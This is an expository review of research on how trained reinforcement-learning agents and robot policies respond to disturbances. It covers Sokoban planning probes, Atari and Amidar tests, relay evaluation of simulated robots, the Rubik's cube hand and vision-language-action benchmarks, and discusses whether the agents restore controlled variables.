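In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained their own DRC agent and looked for the plan inside it. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from the numbers inside a network. One probe takes the 32 numbers for a square and predicts whether the agent will next push a box off that square up, down, left, right or never. Another predicts from which side the agent will next step onto the square. The researchers took the correct answers from what the agent did in the rest of the episode.

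Each probe has only 160 weights, so it is unlikely to solve the puzzle by itself. Probes that received the board instead of the network's state did far worse. The predicted pushes, drawn as arrows on the board, form chains from boxes to targets.

These plans extend far ahead. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a similar probe, applied to a separately trained DRC agent, predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened.

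A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's state at the squares on the short route, and the weights for the direction that leads along the long route at its start. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

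| Route that the researchers edited | Success with the probe's weights | Success with random weights of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99%, depending on the layer | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81%, depending on the layer | 4–32% |

The plan therefore steers the agent, much as the edited channels steered the mouse in the maze, but here the edits changed only the route, not the destination. In harder levels, Taufeeque and colleagues could redirect a box in only about half of cases on average, and the agent seemed to resist edits that would have left the box stuck.

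### A wall across the planned route

In five hand-made levels, Bush and colleagues then added a wall across the obvious route from one box to its target after the agent's first step. Walls never move in the training levels, so the agent had no practice with this. The researchers read the agent's plan at the end of each of the first six steps.

In all five examples, the agent formed a new route for the box. In one, it had planned to push a box straight down to the target, but after the wall appeared, it planned to push the box left, down and then right. In another, the new route went right, down, left and up.

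The arrows would still have run through the wall if nothing had opposed the disturbance. They didn't, which rules out the agent fixing a plan at the start and then only executing it. But this evidence comes from the plan that the probe found, not from the agent's later pushes. Bush and colleagues don't report whether the agent went on to solve these levels.

The five examples were also chosen as illustrations, so five out of five is not a success rate. Even if the levels had been sampled at random, five successes would show with 95% confidence only that the agent succeeds more than 55% of the time.

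The agent seems to have restored a workable route from the box to a target. The route doesn't depend on the agent's position, because the network also formed such routes in levels where the researchers had left out the agent. In some of those levels, the routes later disappeared for no known reason.

### A wall that opens a shortcut

In five other levels, Bush and colleagues removed a wall partway through, which opened a shorter route for one of the boxes. This time the agent changed its plan in only three of them.

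| Wall removed after | Planned route | Shorter route that opened | Did the plan change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Up, right, down | Straight right | Yes |
| Step 1 | Around the wall | Straight down | Yes |
| Step 2 | Left, up, right | Right, up | Yes |
| Step 2 | Up and around the wall | Through the gap | No |
| Step 3 | Right, up, left, down | Left, up | No |

A shortcut doesn't break the existing route, so an agent that controls only whether the box has a workable route would have nothing to correct and could keep its plan. An agent that controls the length of the route should have switched to the shortcut every time. The results fit neither exactly, but they show that the agent doesn't reliably restore the shortest route.

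Bush and colleagues conjecture that the agent treats some routes as complete and stops searching for alternatives to them. The order of the rows in the table fits this, since the agent had more time to complete its route before the later removals. But the researchers show the plan only up to the sixth step, five steps after the earliest removals and three after the latest, so the agent also had less time to respond to the later ones. An agent that was merely slow to switch routes would produce the same pattern.

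### How the network repairs a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explain much of this by examining the weights of the agent from the 2024 paper. The network's three layers have 96 channels in all, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. The researchers identified 59 of the channels as path channels, which store the plan. For example, a high number on a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right.

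To check this, they erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

The network builds a route in these channels as follows:

1. It reads the board and raises the numbers in the path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Small filters extend each path by one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They extend straight lines more strongly than turns.
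3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop the path.
4. The same filters carry a negative number back along the path that led to the obstacle. This weakens the path as far as a square where the box could go another way, and an alternative can then grow from there.
5. When two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker one until a single route remains.

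The fourth step lets the agent abandon a dead end. To test this, the researchers found cases where a planned square next to a square with a negative number lost more than half its strength in one step. They then made the negative number positive. In the channels for pushes more than about ten steps ahead, the planned square kept its strength in 85.1% of cases. In the channels for nearer pushes, it did so in 48.9% of cases, which the researchers attribute to other uses of negative numbers in those channels. In one large level, the same change made the network try to route a box through a wall.

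Taufeeque and colleagues did not add walls during play, but their account implies what should happen if someone did. Because the network reads the board again at every step, a new wall in the path of a box that the agent planned to push straight down produces a negative number in the middle of the route. The filters carry this number up to the box, where it weakens "down" until "down" stops suppressing "left". Meanwhile, a path grows backward from the target, first to the left and then up. When it meets the path from the box, the box has a new route, and the competition between directions removes the rest of the old one.

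This is an extrapolation from one network to another. Bush and colleagues trained their agent for 250 million steps, and Taufeeque and colleagues trained theirs for two billion. However, the 2025 paper found path channels and similar filters in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the agent in the wall experiments probably has them too.

### Does the mechanism predict the missed shortcuts?

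The agent should have more trouble finding shortcuts than detours. A new wall adds a negative value to the existing route, but removing a wall leaves that route as strong as before. At the box's square, the old route's direction still suppresses the direction that leads to the shortcut.

An experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues shows that a route's length affects the network's choice only indirectly. They used a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and set the network's starting state so that each route was missing two squares. The network completed both and kept the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter was missing two, the network chose the shorter one. The network normally finds short routes because they take fewer rounds of computation to connect.

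So the conjecture about completed routes may be right even if the network has no separate record that a route is complete, because the competition makes a route hard to replace once it connects.

But this doesn't predict that the agent will miss every shortcut, and it took the shortcut in three of the five examples. One reason may be that the competition operates only among the channels for near pushes, so the network can store an alternative for later. Taufeeque and colleagues also report that tiny changes, such as moving the agent by one square, sometimes switch the plan in ways they can't explain. The two missed shortcuts could be accidents of this kind.

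There is also evidence that the agent can abandon a long route. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the agent's plan in a nearly empty level, forcing it to push a box along a roundabout route for four steps. When they stopped editing, the agent worked out a shorter route from the box's new position and followed it. This disturbance also took place during the episode, but it changed the network's state instead of the level. It may not be a fair comparison with the removed walls, because the researchers edited only the square where the box stood at each step. The network may never have stored the rest of the roundabout route, in which case the agent had no connected route to give up.

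Removing the wall at different times and letting the episode continue could separate these explanations. If a connected route keeps the agent from switching to the shortcut, its behavior should depend on whether the route had connected when the wall disappeared, not on how many steps had passed. If the agent is just slow, it should switch eventually, provided it hasn't yet pushed the box too far along the old route.

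### What a full test would add

The first thing to add is a success rate. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels for each type of edit by drawing 25 by hand and then rotating and reflecting them, and they could make levels with changing walls the same way. They should record the agent's pushes as well as its plan. Some disturbances would make a level impossible, so they should check each altered level with a conventional solver. Taufeeque and colleagues used such a solver to find the shortest solutions to their levels, which took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level.

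The DRC agent sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box. This seems to give it time to plan, because most of the early circles disappeared when the researchers made it stand still for six steps first. An agent that circles after a disturbance may therefore look like it is breaking down when it might be repairing its plan, though the DRC agent also circles when a level has become unsolvable.

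The second addition is to move boxes and targets. A new wall blocks the route but leaves the box and its target in place, so it can't show what the route is for.

| Change during the episode | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Move an empty target to another square | Whether the agent pushes the box to the target or to the place where the target was |
| Move a box that the agent hasn't touched yet | Whether the network drops the old route and builds one from the new square |
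| Take a finished box off its target | Whether the agent keeps boxes on targets or only delivers each one once |

Given this mechanism, the network could have more trouble adjusting to a moved box than to an added wall. In normal play, each push moves a box by one square, and the network then deletes that one push from its plan. If an experimenter moves the box four squares to the side, most of the old route might stay in the plan with no box on it.

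Taking a box off its target is the most direct form of Powers's test in this game, because the designers wanted the agent to keep all four targets covered, though it may not always do so. In one level from the 2024 paper, the agent keeps trying to put two boxes onto the same target. In other levels, Bush and colleagues saw it start with such a plan and then send one box elsewhere.

The third addition is a fresh episode that starts from the changed position. Without it, a missed shortcut could mean either that the agent is sticking to its old plan or that it would miss the shortcut in that level anyway.

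| After the wall disappears | Fresh episode from the same position | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the long route | Takes the shortcut | The old plan holds the agent back |
| Keeps the long route | Takes the long route | The agent doesn't find this shortcut |
| Takes the shortcut | Takes the shortcut | The agent has updated its plan |

The comparison is fair only if the fresh agent has time to think. In one set of levels, Bush and colleagues placed a box where the obvious push would block a corridor with another box at its far end. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but it needed three steps of standing still to solve that many when the corridor was 14 squares long. A fresh agent that had to move at once could therefore do worse than the interrupted one simply because it had less time to think.

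Dang and Rawlinson (2025), in *HRM-Agent*, ran a similar comparison with a different recurrent network, which had to reach a goal in mazes where doors opened and closed during the episode. The random mazes had five doors, each with a 5% chance of opening or closing at every step. Over ten steps, roughly the length of an average run, the chance that at least one door changed was about 92%. The agents still reached the goal in about 99% of episodes, and their routes were close to the shortest possible on average, which they could not have achieved by replaying a memorized path.

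Dang and Rawlinson trained five agents that carried their internal state from one step to the next and five that reset it at every step. Both kinds reached about 99%. In the agents that carried it over, the state was already closer to its final value when each new round of computation began, and closer still when no door had just changed. This suggests that these agents reused their earlier plan and revised it when the maze changed.

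Their comparison can't replace the one the Sokoban experiment needs. They compared separately trained agents, not one agent with and without its memory. They also counted every door that moved, including doors nowhere near the agent's route. Most importantly, they trained their agents in mazes with moving doors, so the agents could learn not to keep following an old route. The DRC agent had never seen a wall move, so its response to one shows what it learned from levels whose walls stay fixed.

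## Game-playing agents moved off their usual path

The Sokoban agents had too many training levels to memorize a path for each, but agents for Atari 2600 games can memorize one, because each game usually has a fixed start and the original console had no source of random numbers.

### Scoring well with a fixed sequence

An algorithm called the Brute is designed to play this way. It stores every sequence of actions it has tried, along with the screens and rewards that followed. Because nothing in the game is random, one try is enough to learn where a sequence leads. The Brute repeats the best sequence it has found and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one.

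*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* compares the Brute with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes in the last few screens and estimates how much reward each action will lead to. It compares them in the ordinary games and again with sticky actions, where the emulator repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 at each time step. The table gives the average scores after 50 million frames of training.

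| Game | Brute, ordinary | Brute, sticky | DQN, ordinary | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute scored about twice as much as the DQN in the ordinary versions of Asterix and Space Invaders. In an earlier comparison with a different protocol, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

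Sticky actions disturb the agent throughout the episode by randomly delaying its changes of action. A change takes effect immediately 75% of the time, one step late 19% of the time and two steps late 5% of the time. The chance that a sequence with 100 changes has no delays is about 3 in 10 trillion. Some delays are harmless, but eventually one leaves the Brute in a situation for which it has stored nothing useful.

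In this experiment, the researchers trained and scored both methods under the same conditions, so the DQN had practiced with the delays. The results therefore don't show that a DQN trained in an ordinary game would cope with sticky actions. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* reproduces a more relevant test by Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce networks for 61 games, then added random events such as repeated actions. Networks evolved without randomness did significantly worse in these conditions than networks evolved with it.

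An older remedy, described in *First return, then explore* (2020), changes only the start of the game by having the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30. This creates at most 31 openings, and everything after them is still deterministic, so the Brute can learn one sequence for each. In Freeway, the waiting has no effect. Starting from positions that human players reached has the same weakness if there are only a few such positions. Disturbances that continue through the episode are harder to memorize.

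Finding a long sequence of actions without learning can take a lot of computation. *Frog Soup* (2025) describes a search program for a deterministic version of Frogger. The program copied the game at every frame and tried all five actions. Reaching a score of 9, one step further across the water, took at least 1,320 extra simulated steps and 23 minutes. The search for a score of 10 ran out of memory.

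A neural network can also exploit the lack of randomness without storing a list of actions. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. The researchers measured which parts of the screen affected the network's output and concluded that the agent was exploiting the predictable movements of the ball and the opponent, which it hardly needed to watch from frame to frame. From its play alone, the agent had seemed to be luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top.

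### Taking over in the middle of Amidar

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) moved a DQN off its usual path in many ways in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along a network of 88 line segments and earns a reward the first time it covers each one. Five enemies move along the same lines, and the episode ends when one touches the player.

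The researchers wrote their own version of the game so they could change its contents. By default, the enemies followed a fixed schedule regardless of what the player did, as in the deterministic original. The agent received the last four frames as input and trained until its reward leveled off, after about 50 million actions.

In one group of tests, the disturbance happened during play. The agent took control after 100, 200, or any other multiple of 100 steps up to 900. What came before differed:

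- In the human starts, one of four people had been playing. The researchers used 75 recordings that lasted more than 1,000 steps.
- In the agent swaps, another trained agent had been playing. The researchers chose agents with different networks or training, in the hope that they would take different routes.
- In the random-action tests, the agent itself had been playing, but then had to make 10 or 20 random moves before it resumed.

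All three tests put the agent in states off its usual path. The agent's input covers only four frames, so starting a new episode from the same four frames would have had the same effect.

In the other group, the researchers changed the game before play began. This produced states that no player could reach, such as a line segment already filled in at the first step. As a check, they trained a separate agent on each changed game. The table gives that agent's reward as a percentage of what the original agent earned in the unchanged game.

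| Change before play | Reward of an agent trained with the change |
|---|---|
| Add one vertical line segment | 94% |
| Move one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |
| Fill in one to four segments | 77% |
| Start the player in a random place | 90% |

The original agent did worst when the researchers filled in segments or moved the starting place. It mostly stood still, and it often ended an episode without covering a single segment. In one example, filling in one segment reduced its reward by an order of magnitude, even though this left the player less to do. The separately trained agents earned 77% and 90% in these two versions of the game, so the changes had not made it much harder.

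The 14% for removing enemies is strange because fewer enemies should make the game easier. A low score by the original agent in that game would therefore be hard to interpret.

The changes before play led to consistently shorter episodes than the takeovers during play, and to larger errors in the network's estimates of future reward. These estimates were about right in the normal game but always too high in unfamiliar states, and the larger the error, the less the agent earned. The filled segments and random starting places also produced activity in the network's last layer unlike anything in training, which fits the idea that the agent failed because the states were unfamiliar.

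When the researchers made an agent begin every training episode with 50 random moves, its reward almost doubled, both in the human starts and in all the games changed before play. It also did better than the original agent in every other test. The random moves put the player in a different place relative to the enemies' timetable each time, so no single route works. Using a smaller network also made the agent somewhat better at handling the changes, while training for longer made it slightly worse.

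The agents with random openings had no consistent advantage when Witty and colleagues froze the early layers of each network and retrained the rest for 25 million steps with enemies that followed the lines instead of a timetable.

### Why the collapse was not a replay

When segments were already filled in, the Amidar agent did much worse than an agent replaying a fixed sequence of actions would have, so a memorized path doesn't explain the Amidar agent's failure. The enemies follow a fixed timetable, and as long as the filling doesn't affect how the player moves, the same actions would take the player along the same route past the same enemies. The replaying agent would lose only the reward for the filled segments. If its route covered 40 segments, four filled ones would reduce its reward by at most 10%, far less than the Amidar agent's drop when a single segment was filled.

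The agent's actions must therefore have depended on the screen, so it wasn't simply replaying a fixed sequence of moves. It may instead have learned a suitable move for each view along its usual route. During training, the same segments were nearly always filled at any given point on the route, so the network could use them to tell how far along it was. A segment filled too early would have made every later view unfamiliar.

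Changing the starting place supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. On the 9 by 9 grid, the policy that replays eight actions kept moving and ended in the wrong cell. In Amidar, a replay from the wrong place would sometimes push against the edge of a line, but the sequence would soon include a direction the player could move in.

Delfosse and Blüml (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, simplified Atari games and found that agents could fail to cross a road with no cars, or to catch the ball in Pong when the opponent was easier to beat. A fixed sequence of actions that gets across a busy road should also get across an empty one. These agents were evidently responding to the cars or the opponent, but in a way that failed when the game became easier.

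An agent can respond to its surroundings at every step and still never recover. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) examines agents that choose actions using a learned model of their world. In an unfamiliar state, the model's estimates are inaccurate, so the agent chooses a poor action and reaches another unfamiliar state. This continues until the episode ends or the agent happens to return to familiar states. Even then, it may not recover, because its policy had begun to go wrong before it reached the unfamiliar states.

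The collapse in Amidar therefore shows that the agent lacked the skill to play from those states. The collapse doesn't show which variable, if any, the agent controlled on its usual route. Further tests are needed to tell whether it failed because the states were unfamiliar or because it wasn't controlling any variable.

Witty and colleagues' simulator allows one such test because experimenters can change the segments at any step. Suppose the agent covers a segment at step 200 and the experimenter clears it at step 300. An agent that seeks uncovered segments should eventually go back for it, while an agent that follows a learned route would go back only if the route led there. The agent with 50 random opening moves would be the better subject, since it is less likely to stop working when the pattern of segments is unusual.

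*ToyBox* (2018) introduced a set of Atari-like games in which an agent can take over an altered game at any point during play. *Toybox* (2019) tested an Amidar agent with enemies that followed the familiar timetable, followed the game's movement rules, turned at random, or chased the player when it was in their line of sight. The agent made progress at the start under all four rules, but the enemies begin far away, so this doesn't show much about whether it avoids them. The researchers also tried starting the enemies close to the player. They made all these changes before play. Moving an enemy into the agent's path during play would test more directly whether it keeps its distance.

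### Relay runs with simulated robots

The Amidar experiment needed a separately trained agent to show that the game was still playable from the random starting places. An experiment can avoid this check by using only positions from which another agent is known to have succeeded. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) uses this idea in a test called relay evaluation. The test uses simulated robots instead of games: a humanoid, a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". The simulator normally stops a run if the robot falls over.

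The researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on each robot, 160 in all. They recorded 200 runs of each agent, kept the 100 with the highest reward, and picked five states from each of those runs. Another agent then took over from those states. It failed if the simulator ended the run early, usually because the robot fell.

The table gives the average failure rates when the two agents were trained with the same algorithm but different random seeds. SAC, TD3 and PPO are widely used training algorithms.

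| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0% | 60.5% | 81.6% |
| Walker | 26.9% | 36.9% | 70.1% |
| Hopper | 32.6% | 19.8% | 56.5% |
| Ant | 2.7% | 10.0% | 3.5% |

When the original agents continued from their own states, they failed at most 3.9% of the time, so nearly all of these states were recoverable. The four-legged robot is hard to knock over, which explains its low failure rates. Failure rates differed widely between agents. For SAC agents on the humanoid, the standard deviation was 33.9 percentage points, almost as large as the average.

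These failures are not evidence of open-loop replay either, because every ordinary run starts from a slightly different position, and a fixed sequence of forces would be unlikely to keep a two-legged robot upright for 1,000 steps. The agents must correct their balance as they run, but many can do this only when they stay close to their own way of running.

Lan and colleagues watched the robots to find out why they fell. Each agent usually keeps the robot balanced by holding its upper body in a posture that differs from agent to agent. An agent that takes over must first bring the robot from the previous agent's posture to its own without falling.

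Successful takeovers are therefore some of the clearest cases of a trained agent restoring something after a disturbance. The robot returns to the agent's usual posture, and the run continues. In Powers's terms, posture looks like a controlled variable for which each agent has its own reference level. But the evidence comes from watching the robots. The researchers didn't measure how fast the posture returned or push the robot away from it a second time. The posture could also be a side effect of controlling something else, such as speed.

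An agent's estimate of its future reward gives some warning of failure. On the humanoid, SAC agents' estimates averaged 590 in states they had reached themselves. In states reached by other SAC agents, the estimates averaged 305 when the agent took over successfully and 103 when it failed.

The researchers used these estimates to choose starting states for some training episodes, in a method called Self-Trajectory Augmentation. The candidates are states the agent visited earlier in training and after which it earned a high reward over the next 50 steps. The method draws five candidates at random and starts from the one with the lowest estimate, which is probably the least familiar to the current agent.

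| SAC agent takes over the humanoid from | Standard training | Practice from its own old states |
|---|---|---|
| Another SAC agent | 38.0% | 5.8% |
| A TD3 agent | 33.6% | 3.8% |
| A PPO agent | 48.8% | 10.0% |
| A PPO agent trained to resist errors in its observations | 83.8% | 25.2% |

The failure rates in the table fell by at least a factor of three, while the agents' reward in ordinary runs stayed about the same. The choice of starting states mattered, since picking a qualifying state at random reduced the rate in the first row only to 19.7%. Starting training episodes from the states of 16 other agents worked better than using the agent's own old states on the walker and hopper, but worse on the humanoid. Using the states of just one other agent made the humanoid's failure rate higher than with standard training, perhaps because the learner adapted too closely to that agent's way of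 running.

### Starting in another room

Fine-tuning can leave an agent unable to reach its goal from unusual positions. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, using BabyAI and MiniGrid, two sets of gridworld tasks with several rooms and goals such as "go to the red ball". They took a network trained to imitate expert demonstrations and fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning on 50 fixed combinations of layout and goal.

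Before fine-tuning, they let the network explore each layout 100 times with extra randomness in its actions and recorded which rooms it visited. They then started the agent from ten random positions in each of those rooms. They moved the agent before the episode began, and the goal remained reachable. The table shows success rates from the normal and the moved starting positions.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | After PPO | After polychromic PPO |
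|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 34.2% → 30.2% | 46.2% → 21.1% | 80.2% → 60.6% |
| Pick up an object | 21.4% → 15.2% | 33.4% → 12.5% | 63.2% → 33.4% |
| Sequence of instructions | 20.2% → 20.0% | 32.2% → 16.6% | 47.0% → 30.6% |
| Boss level | 20.6% → 23.8% | 38.8% → 26.6% | 45.2% → 34.3% |
| Four Rooms | 70.4% → 65.0% | 89.2% → 15.3% | 92.4% → 88.7% |

In Four Rooms, fine-tuning with PPO raised the normal success rate from 70.4% to 89.2%, but the success rate after moving the agent fell from 65.0% to 15.3%. The original network could already succeed from most of the new positions, so PPO must have removed a skill. The comparison slightly favors the original network because the researchers took the new positions from rooms that it visits, but the drop is too large to come from this alone.

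The reward by itself didn't cause the collapse. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that also trains on reward, reached 89.6% from the normal start in Four Rooms and 82.7% from the moved one. PPO appears to have concentrated on a few successful routes, but those routes need not be fixed sequences of actions.

Polychromic PPO rewards variety by scoring runs in groups of four. A group's score is its average reward multiplied by the share of runs that differ from one another, where two runs differ if they visit different sets of rooms. Suppose a successful run earns 1 and a failed one earns 0. Four successes that visit two different sets of rooms score 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Three successes and a failure that visit four different sets score 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, which is higher. If all four runs visit the same rooms, the score is zero.

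The better results may not come only from the variety. During training, polychromic PPO also picks states partway through a run and starts eight more runs from each, which resembles the practice from old states that made the simulated robots more robust. The moved-start test did not separate the two effects. Testing an agent trained with the extra runs but without the variety score would show how much each contributes.

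Restarts can also make an agent look better than it is. In *Where It Breaks* (2026), researchers trained a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to play Pac-Man, partly by restarting it from saved mid-game positions. In the last stage of training, it made 132 attempts from 11 saved positions. Of these, 96 began with at most 15 of the original 118 ordinary pellets left, including 48 with only one left. Success in these attempts is weak evidence that the agent can finish a whole game. From normal starts on layouts it had not trained on, it did so in 78 of 96 attempts.

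Success rates after a takeover therefore need a baseline that reflects how hard the remaining task is. Lan and colleagues had one because they knew how often the original agent succeeded from the same states. The gridworld test has no equally good baseline, because some of the new rooms may be closer to the goal than the normal start and others farther away. Recording the shortest solution from each position would show whether the agents failed on the long routes or on the unfamiliar ones.

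## Robot policies when the object or the hand is disturbed

When one simulated robot took over from another, it seemed to return to its own posture, but nobody measured the return. OpenAI did measure a recovery. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent policy in simulation by reinforcement learning to manipulate the cube, then ran it on a real robot hand.

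An ordinary program computes the sequence of moves that solves the puzzle, and the policy carries them out one at a time. Each move is either a flip, which brings a different face to the top, or a quarter turn of the top face. During training, the simulator varied the cube's size and mass, the strength of gravity and other properties between episodes, over ranges that widened as the policy improved. The policy therefore had to handle cubes whose properties it did not know in advance.

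### Disturbing the hand during a trial

In 10,000 simulated trials, the researchers asked for 50 flips in a row and interfered after the 10th and the 30th. Without interference, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and the time per flip fell to about 4 seconds as the trial went on.

| Disturbance during the trial | Effect on speed | Effect on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the policy's memory | Slower at once, though less so than at the start of a trial, then faster again | Stayed close to zero |
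| Draw new physical properties at random | Slower, then faster again | Rose more than after the memory was erased |
| Disable a random joint | Never quite as fast as a hand that had lost a joint before the trial | Jumped, then fell gradually |

The average times include only trials that reached 50 flips. Otherwise, trials with the hardest cubes would have dropped out after a disturbance, and the average over the remaining trials would have made the policy appear to recover.

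The time per flip returned to its earlier value, but it probably isn't a controlled variable in Powers's sense. A policy that always flips as fast as it can would also return to 4 seconds. An experimenter could test this by making the cube easier to flip. A policy that controlled the time per flip would still take 4 seconds, while one working at its limit would get faster.

The state of the cube is a better candidate for something the policy restores. The real hand sometimes turned the wrong face by accident, and the best policies usually turned it back without a new instruction, then resumed the original move. When the whole cube slipped instead of one face turning, the policy rearranged its grip and tried again. The hand caused these errors itself, so they are not strictly disturbances. The researchers also poked the real hand and cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy could still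 complete several moves, but the researchers did not count how often.

The policy's memory held information about the physics. Akkaya and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the memory whether a property was above or below average. The network started each trial at chance. Its accuracy soon exceeded 80% for the cube's size but was only 50 to 60% for its mass. In a finer version with eight possible size ranges, uncertainty about the size fell by about 0.9 bits in under five seconds, roughly the duration of the first, slow flip.

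Memory can also hurt performance. The policy failed more often with a memory of the old physics than with no memory, probably because it made movements that suited the old cube. The same might explain why a hand that lost a joint partway through never caught up with one that had lost it earlier. But the hand that lost it earlier also had at least ten more flips to adjust.

### Arms that go back to a learned place

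Most of the robot policies that attracted attention in 2025 and 2026 are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Developers usually start from a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it to imitate recorded robot demonstrations, as *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes. There is generally no reward, so the policy learns what the demonstrator did in similar scenes. If a bottle always stands in the same place, we can't tell whether the policy learned to reach for the bottle or for that place. The same ambiguity arose with the cheese that was always in the corner of the maze.

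LIBERO, the standard test for these models, is a set of simulated tabletop tasks with 50 demonstrations each. Its test scenes are almost identical to its training scenes. Two benchmarks from October 2025 change the scenes more, but only before the episode begins.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved, replaced or removed objects. Nearly all the models that had succeeded in over 90% of the standard tasks failed when objects changed places. OpenVLA and π0, two widely used models, scored zero. The newer π0.5 did best, scoring 38% on one of the four groups of tasks. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle had been. When they put a can of soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup.

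In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven aspects of the scene one at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for some of the models and changes.

| Model | Original | Objects moved or added | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 31.6 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 77.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 70.4 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
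| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 70.3 | 66.4 | 24.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 34.3 | 4.3 | 50.3 |

The figures for objects look milder than those in LIBERO-PRO partly because they include scenes that only add distracting objects. For several models, adding these objects made little difference, while moving the target lowered success a lot.

The last column corresponds to moving the agent in the maze, which can show whether the agent learned a place or memorized a path. But a success rate doesn't show where the arm went, so the low scores could also come from arms that broke down.

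Newer models do better on this benchmark. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across all seven changes, though it doesn't solve large rearrangements of the scene.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) determined where the arm went by recording where the gripper first closed. They tested six models under two changes, both made before the episode. One swapped the requested object with another, and the other left the scene alone but requested a different object from it. Together, the changes distinguish three destinations for the arm.

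| Change before the episode | Steers to the object | Steers to the scene's usual target place | Steers to the named object's usual place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the requested object with another | Its new place | Its old place | Its old place |
| Request a different object in the same scene | Where that object is now | Where the scene's usual target is | Where that object was in its own training task |

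After the swap, five of the six models closed the gripper almost only at the old place. After the second change, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the scene's usual target place almost regardless of the instruction. π0, π0-FAST and, in most runs, π0.5 went to the place they had learned for the named object.

π0.5 was the exception in one respect. After the swap, it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs. Its internal attention, which indicates which parts of the image the network links to a word, also followed the moved object. In π0 and π0-FAST it did not.

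Zhang and colleagues then blocked connections inside π0.5 to test whether it used this information. The instruction can affect the movement by two routes. The parts of the image that match the object's name can pass its location to the part of the network that generates movements, or that part of the network can read the instruction directly. With a stricter count that excluded ambiguous cases, the intact model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64.

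The network therefore used the object's current position, but the place it had learned for that name usually determined where it reached. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 runs even without the direct route, because both routes led to the same place.

### Moving the target while the arm is reaching

In all these tests the object was in its new place from the first image. A disturbance during the reach adds another difficulty, which Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) call target-response collapse in *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning*. They tested two world-action models, FastWAM and ImageWAM, which predict future images as well as movements. Both had learned only from demonstrations with stationary targets.

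In the main test, FastWAM had to grasp a roller with two simulated arms. The researchers let it execute 0, 8, 16, 32 or 48 actions, then moved the roller to one of 63 positions on a grid 48 cm wide and 36 cm deep. The model then received an image of the roller in its new position and made a new plan. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 945 trials.

They measured how far the planned grasp moved with the roller. Let *x* be the roller's original position, *x*′ = *x* + *λu* its new one, where *u* is the direction of the move and *λ* its length, and *F* the planned grasp point. The response gain is

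*g* = *u* · (*F*(*x*′) − *F*(*x*)) / *λ*.

A gain *g* of 1 means that the grasp moves as far as the roller, and a gain of 0 means that it doesn't move in that direction at all. The fraction of the disturbance that remains is 1 − *g*, so if the roller moves 12 cm, the remaining distance is 12(1 − *g*) cm.

| Actions before the move | Gain | Left uncorrected after a 12 cm move | Grasps that succeeded |
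|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.897 | 1.2 cm | 95.8% |
| 8 | 0.806 | 2.3 cm | 84.1% |
| 16 | 0.636 | 4.4 cm | 67.2% |
| 32 | 0.225 | 9.3 cm | 30.2% |
| 48 | 0.078 | 11.1 cm | 19.6% |

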